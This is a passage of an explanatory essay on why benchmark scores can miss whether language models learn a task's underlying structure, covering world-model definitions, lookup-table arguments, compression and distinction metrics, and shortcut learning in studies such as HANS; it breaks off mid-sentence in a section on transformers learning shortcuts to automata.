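# Why benchmark scores can miss whether a language model has learned the structure of a task

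## Task scores and the structure behind a task

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the turn-by-turn directions of taxi rides in Manhattan. The next turns the models proposed were legal nearly 100% of the time. This result does not settle whether the models also have a map of Manhattan, and researchers still disagree about whether they do.

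The same uncertainty affects much of the testing of AI systems. A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually scores a model's outputs, such as whether an answer is right, a move is legal or a route reaches its destination. Judging a model only by its outputs on given inputs is called functional evaluation. Most tasks also have an underlying structure, which consists of the states the task can be in and the rules that lead from one state to the next. For taxi routes, the structure is the street network, and for game transcripts, it is the board positions and the rules of play. A high score shows that a model's outputs fit the structure on the inputs tested, but not how the model produced them.

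The term "functional benchmark" is also used for tests that generate fresh problems from a template. Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, give an example in which Sally buys 2 red apples and 3 green ones and the model must say how much fruit she bought. The template varies the two numbers, as well as the irrelevant name and colours, and a small function adds the numbers to get the correct answer each time. Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 problems in the MATH benchmark in this way. When they credited a model with a problem only if it solved the original and every fresh version, accuracy fell by 58% to 80% for the large language models of the time, though they expected better prompting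 to reduce the drop. This measure is harsh, because a model that got each version right 80% of the time, at random, would show a drop of about 49% over three fresh versions without having memorised anything.

Template tests detect a model that has memorized the answers to a fixed list of questions, but they also measure only outputs. From here on, "functional evaluation" means judging a model by its outputs alone, wherever the questions come from.

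### Language models, states and automata

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in the taxi case, single directions such as E or NW. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training data. To produce a text or a route, the software picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

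The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between input and output. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Developers often train a model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, which changes the weights again. This is called fine-tuning.

The large language models behind chat assistants are trained on enormous and varied collections of text. The taxi models have the same general design but were trained only on rides. This makes them convenient to study, because anyone can check every turn against the real street map, while nobody has a comparable map of everything a chat assistant might talk about.

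A much smaller map is enough to explain what a state is. It has three intersections, A, B and C, joined by two-way streets. B is east of A, C is north of B, and a diagonal street links A and C.

| Taxi is at | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A | E to B, NE to C |
| B | W to A, N to C |
| C | S to B, SW to A |

A taxi that drives east and then north from A ends up at C, and so does a taxi that drives northeast from A. They took different routes, but the same sequences of moves are now open to both. A state is everything about the past that matters for what can happen next, so the two taxis are in the same state.

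The table is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a finite set of states with one fixed next state for each state and symbol. Moves missing from the table, such as driving S from A, all lead to an extra "reject" state that has no way out.

In the data of Vafa and colleagues, each sequence begins with an origin and a destination, and the ride may end only at that destination. Each state during a ride is therefore a pair made up of the current intersection and the destination. With three intersections there are nine pairs, plus one state for a finished ride. With the 4,580 intersections in their graph of Manhattan, there are about 21 million states.

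Knowing the states takes much less storage than listing the legal routes. The three rows above are enough to check whether a route of any length is legal. A list of the legal routes from A would need 1,048,576 entries just for the routes of exactly twenty moves.

### Two meanings of "has a world model"

A world model here means a model's own version of the structure underlying a task. Researchers do not agree on what counts as having one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its generated images look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may judge it by whether it improves performance on a task. Papers can then report strong progress even though their results can't be compared. For language models, the main disagreement is over whether to judge by a model's outputs or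 its internals.

Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the DFA by a model's outputs. A model has recovered the DFA if, after every legal history, such as the drive E, N from A, the continuations it can generate are exactly those the true rules allow. Formally, G(s) = R(q) for every state q and every history s that leads to q, where R(q) is the set of continuations the rules allow from q and G(s) is the set the model can generate after s. Trained models give nearly every token some probability, so in practice the definition needs a probability threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1% per token in the taxi experiments.

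This is a demanding standard. On the small map, a model that moved back and forth between A and B forever would never make an illegal move, but it would still fail because it would never allow the legal turns towards C. The definition sets no conditions on what happens inside the model, though, so anything that generates the right set of sequences meets it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look inside the network instead of at its scores. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a neural network that turns camera images of a living room into motor commands. The network contains a world model if some simple function of its activations yields a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan.

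More exactly, let w be the true state of the world, α the camera that turns w into an input, f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations, and g the function that reads the activations. Let φ(w) be a direct description of the world, here the floor plan with the robot marked on it. The condition is that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w), at least to a good approximation. This means the floor plan read from the activations has to match the one drawn by looking at the room.

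The most important word in this definition is "simple", by which Li and colleagues typically mean a linear function, a weighted sum of the activations. If g could be arbitrarily complicated, it might compute the floor plan by itself, and we would learn little about the network from finding it. They also add conditions to exclude trivial cases, including that the network must have learned the representation rather than received it ready-made in the input, and that the representation must have a causal effect on the output.

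The two definitions also differ in how much structure they require. Li and colleagues require only the current state and deliberately leave out the ability to work out the results of actions. A taxi model could meet their definition if its activations clearly marked the taxi as being at C, even if nothing inside the model encoded where S leads from there. The output-based definition also covers the rules, because a model that has them wrong will eventually allow an illegal continuation or exclude a legal one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires the rules to be inside the model too, so its world model must include how actions change the state and how observations arise from it.

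The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the research on world models into three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence is performance on navigation, planning and games. Representational evidence is information that researchers can decode from a model's activations, such as a board position. Mechanistic evidence is a finding that editing that representation changes the model's moves. The survey rates all three kinds of evidence as growing.

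### The lookup table

The definitions differ most clearly on a tic-tac-toe program that Li and colleagues describe. The program looks up the sequence of moves so far in a stored table and returns the next board. Such a table is feasible, since two players can fill nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and it never makes a mistake. If the program uses its table to generate play, it produces exactly the sequences the rules allow, so it has a world model by the output-based definition, though Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say so.

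A table with a row for each sequence of tic-tac-toe moves can have two rows for the same board. In one, X takes the centre, O takes a corner and X takes an edge. In the other, X takes the edge first and the centre second, with O in the same corner. Nothing connects the two rows, so corrupting one leaves the other unchanged.

Once the program has fetched a row, that row is a readable board, so the internal definition alone would arguably count the table as having a world model. Another of the extra conditions excludes the table by requiring that the output not already contain the supposed world model in an easily readable form. Looking inside a system cannot establish whether it has a world model without some account of which internal findings are trivial.

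A model can also have an accurate internal map and still make mistakes in its output. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, report a highly faithful internal map in one of the taxi models, even though its routes sometimes go where there is no street. That model has a world model by the internal definition but not by the output-based one. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the similar example of someone who reliably gets lost because they are holding a good map of Toronto the wrong way round. It would be odd to conclude that they have no map.

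The lookup-table argument is much older than language models. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, finds a passing mention of it by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956. The philosopher Ned Block gave the first thorough treatment in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

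Block imagines a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a stored list. English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, and a large, well-funded team could in principle list all those in which one side's replies are sensible. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way until the hour is up. It always replies sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

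Block accepts that beings with mental machinery quite different from ours, such as Martians, could be intelligent, and he rules out only certain ways of producing the behaviour. To the objection that he is redefining "intelligence", he replies with the example of a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. Anyone who learned of the trick would stop crediting the player with the brilliance of the games.

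Not everyone accepts this. McDermott argues that the table might be an optimised version of an intelligent program, produced by automatic transformation with no team of authors, in which case it isn't obvious that the intelligence has been lost. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Both objections concern what should count as intelligent. Model evaluation needs only the weaker claim that very different processes can produce the same outputs over a limited range, and McDermott's optimised program is an example of that.

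Real language models cannot be complete tables of this kind. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) puts the number of possible 100-word conversations over a 10,000-word vocabulary at 10^400, far more than any physical storage could hold. But a model could still be a partial table, or a mixture of stored patterns and something better. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes as its null hypothesis that large language models merely memorise and repeat, and concludes that rejecting it requires close study of how they learn and how they work internally. Yetman argues that representations do drive part of what large language models do, and contrasts this with table look-up. Look-up works only for stored entries, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

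### What a score leaves out

Block's machine has a stored reply to everything an interrogator could say within the hour, so no question in that time would expose it. A benchmark is a weaker test than that interrogation because it tries only a sample of inputs, and the people who rely on the score mostly care about other inputs. Li and colleagues observe that the crucial question is often whether high performance could extend at all beyond the current test distribution, meaning the kinds of input the test draws on.

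On the three-intersection map, the three-row DFA and a list of all 1,048,576 legal twenty-move routes from A give identical answers for routes of that length, so they would earn identical scores. Only the DFA covers a twenty-first move. If the diagonal street between A and C closes, the DFA needs two deletions, but the list needs more than a million because only 1,024 of its routes avoid that street.

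Vafa and colleagues found that their models' routes broke down when they forced frequent detours, which is a practical problem for taxis because roads close. They also had larger uses in mind, such as mapping a city from driving directions alone, which would be possible if a sequence model recovered the structure behind its data. People have similar hopes for models of proteins, genes and chemical reactions. A model that only predicts well within its data would be a poor guide to any of these.

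*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from astronomy. Kepler's geometric patterns predicted the orbits of the planets very accurately. Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. Kepler and Newton would both have scored very well on a test that covered only orbits.

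## Why nearly perfect next-step prediction can hide a missing state

If a model's next-step predictions were exactly right after every possible history, it would have a world model by the output-based definition. Vafa and colleagues prove this for any task that a DFA can describe. But real models are only nearly right, and the proof doesn't extend to them. A model can make legal moves 99.9% of the time without tracking the state at all.

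### Exact next-step prediction

A model satisfies what Vafa and colleagues call exact next-token prediction if, after every legal history, it gives some probability to every legal next token and none to any illegal one. In symbols, m(a | s) > 0 if and only if a is legal in q, where m(a | s) is the probability that the model gives token a after history s, and q is the state that s leads to. They show that a model meets this condition if and only if it recovers the DFA, meaning that G(s) = R(q) for every legal history s.

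A model that can generate exactly the legal continuations must be exactly right about single next tokens, because some continuations are only one token long. The converse also holds. Suppose the model is exactly right about single next tokens, and take any longer continuation. The rules allow it only if they allow each step, because the reject state has no way out. The model can generate it only if it gives each step some probability. These two conditions agree at every step, so they agree on the whole continuation. On the small map, the drive E, N, S from A is legal because E is legal at A, N at B and S at C, so a model that is right at each of those points will allow the drive.

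This doesn't justify the next-token test, which earlier researchers used for chess and Othello, because the test is much weaker than the condition in the proof. It measures the share of a model's top predictions that are legal and ignores the rest of the model's predictions, so the model that alternates forever between A and B would pass. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, likewise warn that a model can have 100% next-token accuracy while misrepresenting the true probabilities.

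The test also averages over many histories, and an average can be almost perfect even when the exact condition fails. Abudy and colleagues trained very small networks on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They scored each network by the probability it gave to the correct symbols and compared this with the best possible score. One network came within 0.2% of the best score on the test strings, even though it gave a correct symbol a probability of zero at least once. Its score would have been infinitely bad without an adjustment that replaced zeros with a tiny positive number.

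### Cumulative Connect-4

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified board game to show how wide the gap can be. In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows. They may choose any column that still has room, and play until the grid is full, even if someone has lined up four disks. The legal moves depend only on how many disks each column holds, so those seven numbers are the state. Each number ranges from 0 to n, which gives (n + 1)^7 states, or 823,543 for the usual six rows.

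Suppose a model picks one of the seven columns uniformly at random, regardless of the previous moves. Each column is full in one out of every n + 1 states, so if we count every state once, the model's move is legal with probability n/(n + 1). With six rows this is 6/7, or 85.7%. With 1,000 rows it is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

The taller grid has more than 10^21 states, and the model does not distinguish between any of them. It scores well only because full columns are rare. Drawing the test positions from random games would change the figures somewhat, but on a tall grid the first column fills up only near the end of such a game, so any guess would be legal at nearly every earlier position.

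The missing state matters a great deal over a whole game. With six rows, a game lasts 42 moves, and the chance that 42 random picks are all legal is about 1 in 22,000. With 1,000 rows, the chance of completing a legal game falls to about 1 in 94 billion. Making the grid taller improves the model's next-step score but makes it far less likely to complete a legal game.

### States that differ only later

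The random player scores well because most boards allow the same next moves. We need longer continuations to tell two such boards apart. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, guarantees that such continuations exist.

Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. This sorts all histories into groups, and the two drives from A to C on the small map, for example, belong to the same group. According to the theorem, a DFA can describe a task if and only if the number of groups is finite, and the smallest such DFA has exactly one state for each group. For any two of its states, therefore, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. The strings of a's and b's above have no DFA because three a's must be followed by three b's, four a's by four b's, and so on, which makes the number of groups infinite.

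The theorem also offers a way to reconstruct an unknown DFA. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the L* algorithm, which checks whether sequences belong to a language and uses the answers to sort histories into groups. Once the algorithm has a candidate DFA, it needs an oracle that either confirms the candidate or supplies a sequence on which the candidate fails. Someone testing a language model can easily check individual sequences but usually has no such oracle, so a difference may remain hidden in a longer continuation that nobody has tried.

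Two different boards can be hard to tell apart by their legal moves. Boards P and Q each have seven columns and six rows, and are empty except for two disks, which are in column 1 on P and column 2 on Q. Every column is open on both boards, so their legal next moves are identical, and any sequence of up to four moves is also legal on both. Only two of the 16,807 possible five-move sequences distinguish the boards. Five moves in column 1 are legal on Q but not on P, where the column has room for only four more disks, and the reverse is true for column 2.

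Vafa and colleagues call the set of continuations that two states share, R(q₁) ∩ R(q₂), their Myhill-Nerode interior. The Myhill-Nerode boundary, written here as B(q₁, q₂), contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂ and that stay in the interior until their last step. A sequence of five moves in column 1 is in B(Q, P). A sequence of six is not, because the fifth move is already illegal from P. The order of the states matters, since B(P, Q) contains a sequence of five moves in column 2 instead.

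Boundary continuations can be long even though they stop at the first difference. The players might fill the other columns before returning to column 1, so the continuations in B(Q, P) range from 5 to 39 moves. On a grid with 1,000 rows, any two boards with fewer than 100 disks in every column allow the same sequences for the next 900 moves, so a next-step test can't detect whether a model has confused them.

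Standard training also does little to make a language model keep a summary of the state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, use the term "belief state" for a summary of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the full history would. They point out that a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can look back at all the earlier tokens whenever it makes a prediction, so it can predict the next token perfectly without having a belief state in its final activations at each step. This is consistent with the equivalence result, which covers the sequences a model generates but not what it stores while generating them.

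Teoh and colleagues propose an extra training goal, in which a small additional network predicts the model's next internal summary from its current summary and the next token. They prove that if training achieves both this goal and next-token prediction perfectly, the summary must be a belief state. One could then repeatedly predict a token from the summary and update the summary with that token, without going back to the history.

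### The compression and distinction metrics

The metrics proposed by Vafa and colleagues compare the true boundary between two states with the boundary in a model's own outputs. The procedure starts with two states, q₁ and q₂, and a history that leads to each, s₁ and s₂. The model's boundary, M(s₁, s₂), contains the continuations that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂, again stopping at the first difference. Accepting a continuation means giving each of its tokens a probability above a chosen threshold, ε. Two ratios then measure how well the boundaries match:

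Boundary recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (G(s₁) \ G(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

Boundary precision = |M(s₁, s₂) ∩ (R(q₁) \ R(q₂))| / |M(s₁, s₂)|

The vertical bars denote the number of continuations in a set, and G(s₁) \ G(s₂) contains those that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Recall is the share of the real differences between the states that appear in the model's outputs. Precision is the share of the differences in the model's outputs that are real.

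The distinction metric averages precision and recall over randomly chosen pairs of different states. The compression metric uses pairs of histories that lead to the same state, so that q₁ = q₂. These pairs have no true boundary, so recall would require dividing by zero, and the metric uses only precision. Any difference between the continuations the model accepts after the two histories is a mistake. A pair scores 1 if there are no differences and 0 otherwise.

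The random Connect-4 player shows why both metrics are necessary. The histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" both leave one disk in each of the first two columns, and the player accepts the same continuations after both because it accepts the same continuations after every history. Its compression score is therefore perfect, but its recall is zero because it never separates two boards that differ. A model that stored every history separately, with scattered errors, could have high recall and poor compression.

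The sets in these formulas are usually far too large to list, so Vafa and colleagues estimated the scores from samples. To test compression in the taxi models, they generated 30 complete continuations after one history and checked whether every token also cleared the threshold after the other history. A model that passes might still fail on a continuation outside the sample, so this score is an upper bound. For distinction, they worked out the true boundary from continuations of up to five steps and sampled the model's boundary. The compression score also depends on the length of the continuations. One taxi model scored 100% when they compared only single next tokens, but 50% with full continuations.

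### The seating puzzle

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on a puzzle in which three people, A, B and C, sit in three seats. Each statement is a clue, such as "A is in seat 1" or "B is two seats away from C". The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far, starting with all six. A new statement is valid if it leaves at least one arrangement possible. The table shows the arrangements that remain after three short histories, each written as the people in seats 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

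| Statements so far | Arrangements left | Valid statements of the form "X is in seat k" |
|---|---|---|
| A in seat 1, B in seat 2 | ABC | A in 1, B in 2, C in 3 |
| C in seat 3, A in seat 1 | ABC | A in 1, B in 2, C in 3 |
| A in seat 1 | ABC, ACB | A in 1, B in 2, C in 3, C in 2, B in 3 |

The first two histories use different statements but determine the same arrangement. A model with the right states must accept the same next statements after both. If it accepts "C is in seat 3" after one and rejects it after the other, it fails the compression test for this pair.

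The third history doesn't determine which of B and C is in seat 2 and which is in seat 3. Among single statements that place a person in a seat, only "C is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 3" distinguish this state from the first one. Both are valid when we know only that A is in seat 1, and both become invalid once we also know that B is in seat 2. Suppose a model accepts both statements after "A is in seat 1" but rejects only "C is in seat 2" after "B is in seat 2" is added. It has detected one of the two differences, so its recall is 1/2.

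Vafa and colleagues did not have access to the language models' token probabilities, so they asked each model whether a further statement was valid. The models could write out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). For each compression test, they wrote two sets of statements that led to the same state and tried five continuations after both. The model failed if its verdict on any continuation differed between the two sets. For distinction recall, they sampled up to five statements from the true boundary. They did not measure distinction precision because it would have taken too many queries.

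They also gave the models ordinary puzzles in which the statements determined the whole arrangement. In these 2024 results, GPT-4 solved every such puzzle but did much worse on the new metrics. The last row below gives the expected scores for a model that chose every verdict by coin flip.

| | Task accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
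| Seven other models | 0.77–0.98 | 0.08–0.53 | 0.18–0.57 |
| Coin flips | not applicable | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The other models were GPT-3.5 turbo and versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5. The paper's text says no model exceeded 0.40 on compression, but its results table gives 0.53 for the largest Qwen model. Even that model failed on almost half of the states.

The compression test is strict, so a model can score 0.21 while getting most verdicts right. If it got each verdict wrong 16% of the time, independently, its verdicts would match on all five continuations in about 21% of cases. GPT-4's recall of 0.56 would similarly correspond to an error rate of about 25%, because the model has to accept a statement after one history and reject it after the other. These error rates are still high for a puzzle with only six arrangements, particularly for a model that solved every completed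 version.

GPT-4's low recall could also come from misinterpreting what counts as a valid statement. If it treated "valid" as "already implied", for example, it would reject "C is in seat 2" after "A is in seat 1" and miss a real difference. But this would not lower its compression score, because two histories that leave the same arrangements possible also imply the same things. A model fails the compression test only if its answers depend on something other than the arrangements, such as the wording or order of the clues.

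### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the seating experiment on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These models might do much better on a puzzle this small. The closest evidence comes from tests that measure related abilities in different ways.

*Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (2025) tested whether models could solve every puzzle in a group that shared the same logical structure. Most models could do this for simple deductions. When the puzzles required seven or eight steps of reasoning, even reasoning models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost no groups completely. As with compression, one mistake fails a whole group, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the models got nearly every puzzle wrong.

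A chess experiment comes closer to the boundary idea. In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, the opening moves of 10,000 real games and asked it to write down the board. They then sampled four-move sequences that were legal from the model's board and checked how many were also legal from the real one. The share fell from about 0.6 after 5 moves of play to 0.015 after 50. They report that the probability of a legal next move still stayed near one.

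Harang and colleagues chose this measure because comparing boards square by square can be misleading. A model that omits only a king gets more than 98% of the squares right, but the resulting position is impossible in chess. Their measure can also mislead, because a model might track the game well enough to play and still make errors when it writes out the board. They accept that such errors do not prove that the model has lost track of the state, and they found that the result can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

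A more recent model shows a similar decline over long histories. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can give the complete state of a small simulated world after a list of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event but only 13% of the time after 64. We might expect roughly this decline if small errors accumulate. If the model had an independent 95% chance of handling each event correctly, and never recovered from a mistake, it would be right about 4% of the time after 64 events. A one-step score of 95% is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a longer history.

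Chain of thought can make the task much easier if the model writes down the state as it goes. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to write down the state after every step of a task with 60 states. The models performed almost perfectly, even on combinations of inputs not seen in training. Zhang and colleagues also report scores of nearly 100% on metrics that they too call compression and distinction, but these metrics compare which neurons are active inside the model. The scores therefore aren't comparable to GPT-4's 0.21, which measures the consistency of its answers.

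*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) also takes the output-based approach, applying it to language models fine-tuned for planning. It examines whether the probabilities these models assign to actions separate valid actions from invalid ones. The test is demanding because the fine-tuning data contain only valid plans, so the models have to learn what the rules forbid without seeing examples of it.

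### Known rules and a chosen threshold

Researchers can compute these scores only if they know the true states and rules. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa says the team chose streets and board games because it "needed test beds where we know what the world model is". The metrics therefore can't be used where a recovered world model would be most valuable, such as in a scientific field whose rules are still unknown. Vafa and colleagues suspect that the ideas behind compression and distinction would carry over to richer settings, but they leave this to future work.

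The scores also depend on the threshold. If a model gives a legal turn a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another that leads to the same state, it fails the compression test at ε = 1%, even though the two predictions are almost the same. A much lower threshold removes this problem but accepts continuations to which the model assigns very low probability. When Vafa and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1% to one in a million for one taxi model, compression precision rose from 0.46 to 0.99, while distinction recall fell from 1.00 to 0.11. No threshold they tried gave that model high scores on every metric. The seating test avoids the problem by asking for a verdict in words, though the result may depend on how the question is phrased.

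Finally, a failed compression test does not show where the error arose. Beckmann and colleagues took pairs of taxi routes that ended at the same intersection and changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest. Yet in nearly every case, they could read the correct intersection from the model's activations at the end of both routes. The model therefore represented the taxi's location correctly when the test began, and its errors came later, during the longer drives that the test required.

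## How shortcuts produce high benchmark scores

The random Connect-4 player scores well on a tall grid only because full columns are rare. Trained models can also do well by following a rule that happens to fit the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that scores well on the usual test data but fails when conditions change.

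In the simplest example from Geirhos and colleagues, a neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify them by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing it on more pictures like these wouldn't reveal which rule it uses, because all three give the right answers. When the researchers moved the objects, accuracy fell to chance, so the network had been relying on location.

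Nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was what mattered. Which rule the network learned depended on its inductive bias, the kind of function a learner tends to settle on when the data leave several possible. A convolutional network could not have used location, because it treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in a picture.

Shortcuts can raise a language model's benchmark score in at least three ways. The answer options may contain cues to the right answer, the training and test data may share a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere, or the model may use a method that works only for a limited range of inputs.

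### Answering without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. They tested it on questions they had kept out of its training data. The last column below estimates how often the model recognised the right option, assuming it guessed at random the rest of the time.

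| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU consists of questions from human exams in many subjects, each with four options. MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, for a total of ten. This makes blind guessing less successful, but the options-only model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, probably because the machine-written options are recognisable.

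In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. When Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *HellaSwag* (2019), people scored above 95% and the best models below 48%. Zellers and colleagues had tried to remove cues by using a series of classifiers to select machine-written wrong endings that were hard to detect. Chandak and colleagues cite Chizhov and colleagues, who later scored up to 70% by prompting models without the question. Chizhov and colleagues then created GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset on which this prompting is less successful. But the fine-tuned model did even better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, so removing the cues that one method uses can leave many that another method can use.

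These figures show how much of a score could come from the answer options, but a model that also sees the question may not use the cues in them. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

Chandak and colleagues found more direct evidence that multiple choice inflates scores. They gave Qwen2.5-7B hard problems from the MATH benchmark, both with options and as open questions, and checked the open answers with a rule-based program. Agreement between the multiple-choice results and the program's verdicts was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself. They recommend asking open questions and having a second language model compare each answer with a reference answer. Even a very small model did this almost perfectly on MATH, with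 an agreement of 0.97. Open questions remove the cues in the options, though the questions themselves may contain cues.

### Word overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) is the classic study of a regularity shared by training and test data. It concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. McCoy et al. suspected that models treated a sentence as implying any other sentence made up of its words. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies the same thing.

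In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs, 2,158 pairs fit the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. If test data had the same proportions, a model that got every contradicting pair wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, in which the rule is right only half the time. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. Some templates cover two narrower versions of the rule that a model might follow. The first is that a sentence implies any unbroken string of its words, but "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced". The second is that a sentence implies any complete clause within it, but "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept".

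They tested four models, including BERT, which was among the best of its time but is far smaller than today's large language models. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

| Test | First sentence implies second | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap | 95% | 16% |
| HANS, unbroken string | 99% | 4% |
| HANS, complete clause | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. It averaged about 55% on HANS, close to chance, because it answered "implies" almost every time. It got every pair wrong when the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

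McCoy and colleagues think BERT probably represented the difference between subjects and objects, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use this information for inference. They point to earlier work in which the same model did well on grammatical tests that require telling the two apart.

To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs with the same structure as HANS to the training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, while its MNLI score stayed at about 84%. BERT might have learned only the templates, so they also left some templates out of the training data. It did well on some of the omitted templates but got 0% on others. They then tested it on another researcher's set of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. On pairs where the correct answer was "does not imply", accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33%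 for long ones. BERT had learned something more general than the templates, but apparently not the full rule.

A common check for shortcuts is to test a model on a dataset for the same task that is unlike its training data, or "out of distribution". This works only if the shortcut fails on the new dataset. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* that shortcuts often still work there. They studied question-answering models, much smaller than current chat assistants, that were trained on a dataset called SQuAD to find the answer in a given passage.

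For each of five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question, one study divided the SQuAD test questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. It measured a model's reliance on the shortcut by the drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. The study then ranked the models by average reliance and compared this with their rankings by accuracy on other datasets, which served as out-of-distribution tests. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the agreement was 0.76 for AdversarialQA, 0.70 for the ordinary SQuAD test, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were therefore much worse at revealing shortcuts than the SQuAD test they were supposed to improve on.

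One reason is that the other datasets contain the same shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on SearchQA and TriviaQA, accuracy fell by about 15% on questions where the shortcuts didn't work, compared with 3% for a model trained on SQuAD. Their method can only detect shortcuts that someone has already identified.

### Reproducing an automaton without its steps

A model can also learn a method that gives the right answers without following a task's rules one step at a time. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to output an automaton's state after each input in a sequence. The obvious method starts from the initial state and applies one rule per input, so a sequence of 100 inputs takes 100 steps. But a transformer processes all the inputs together in a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than the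 number of inputs.

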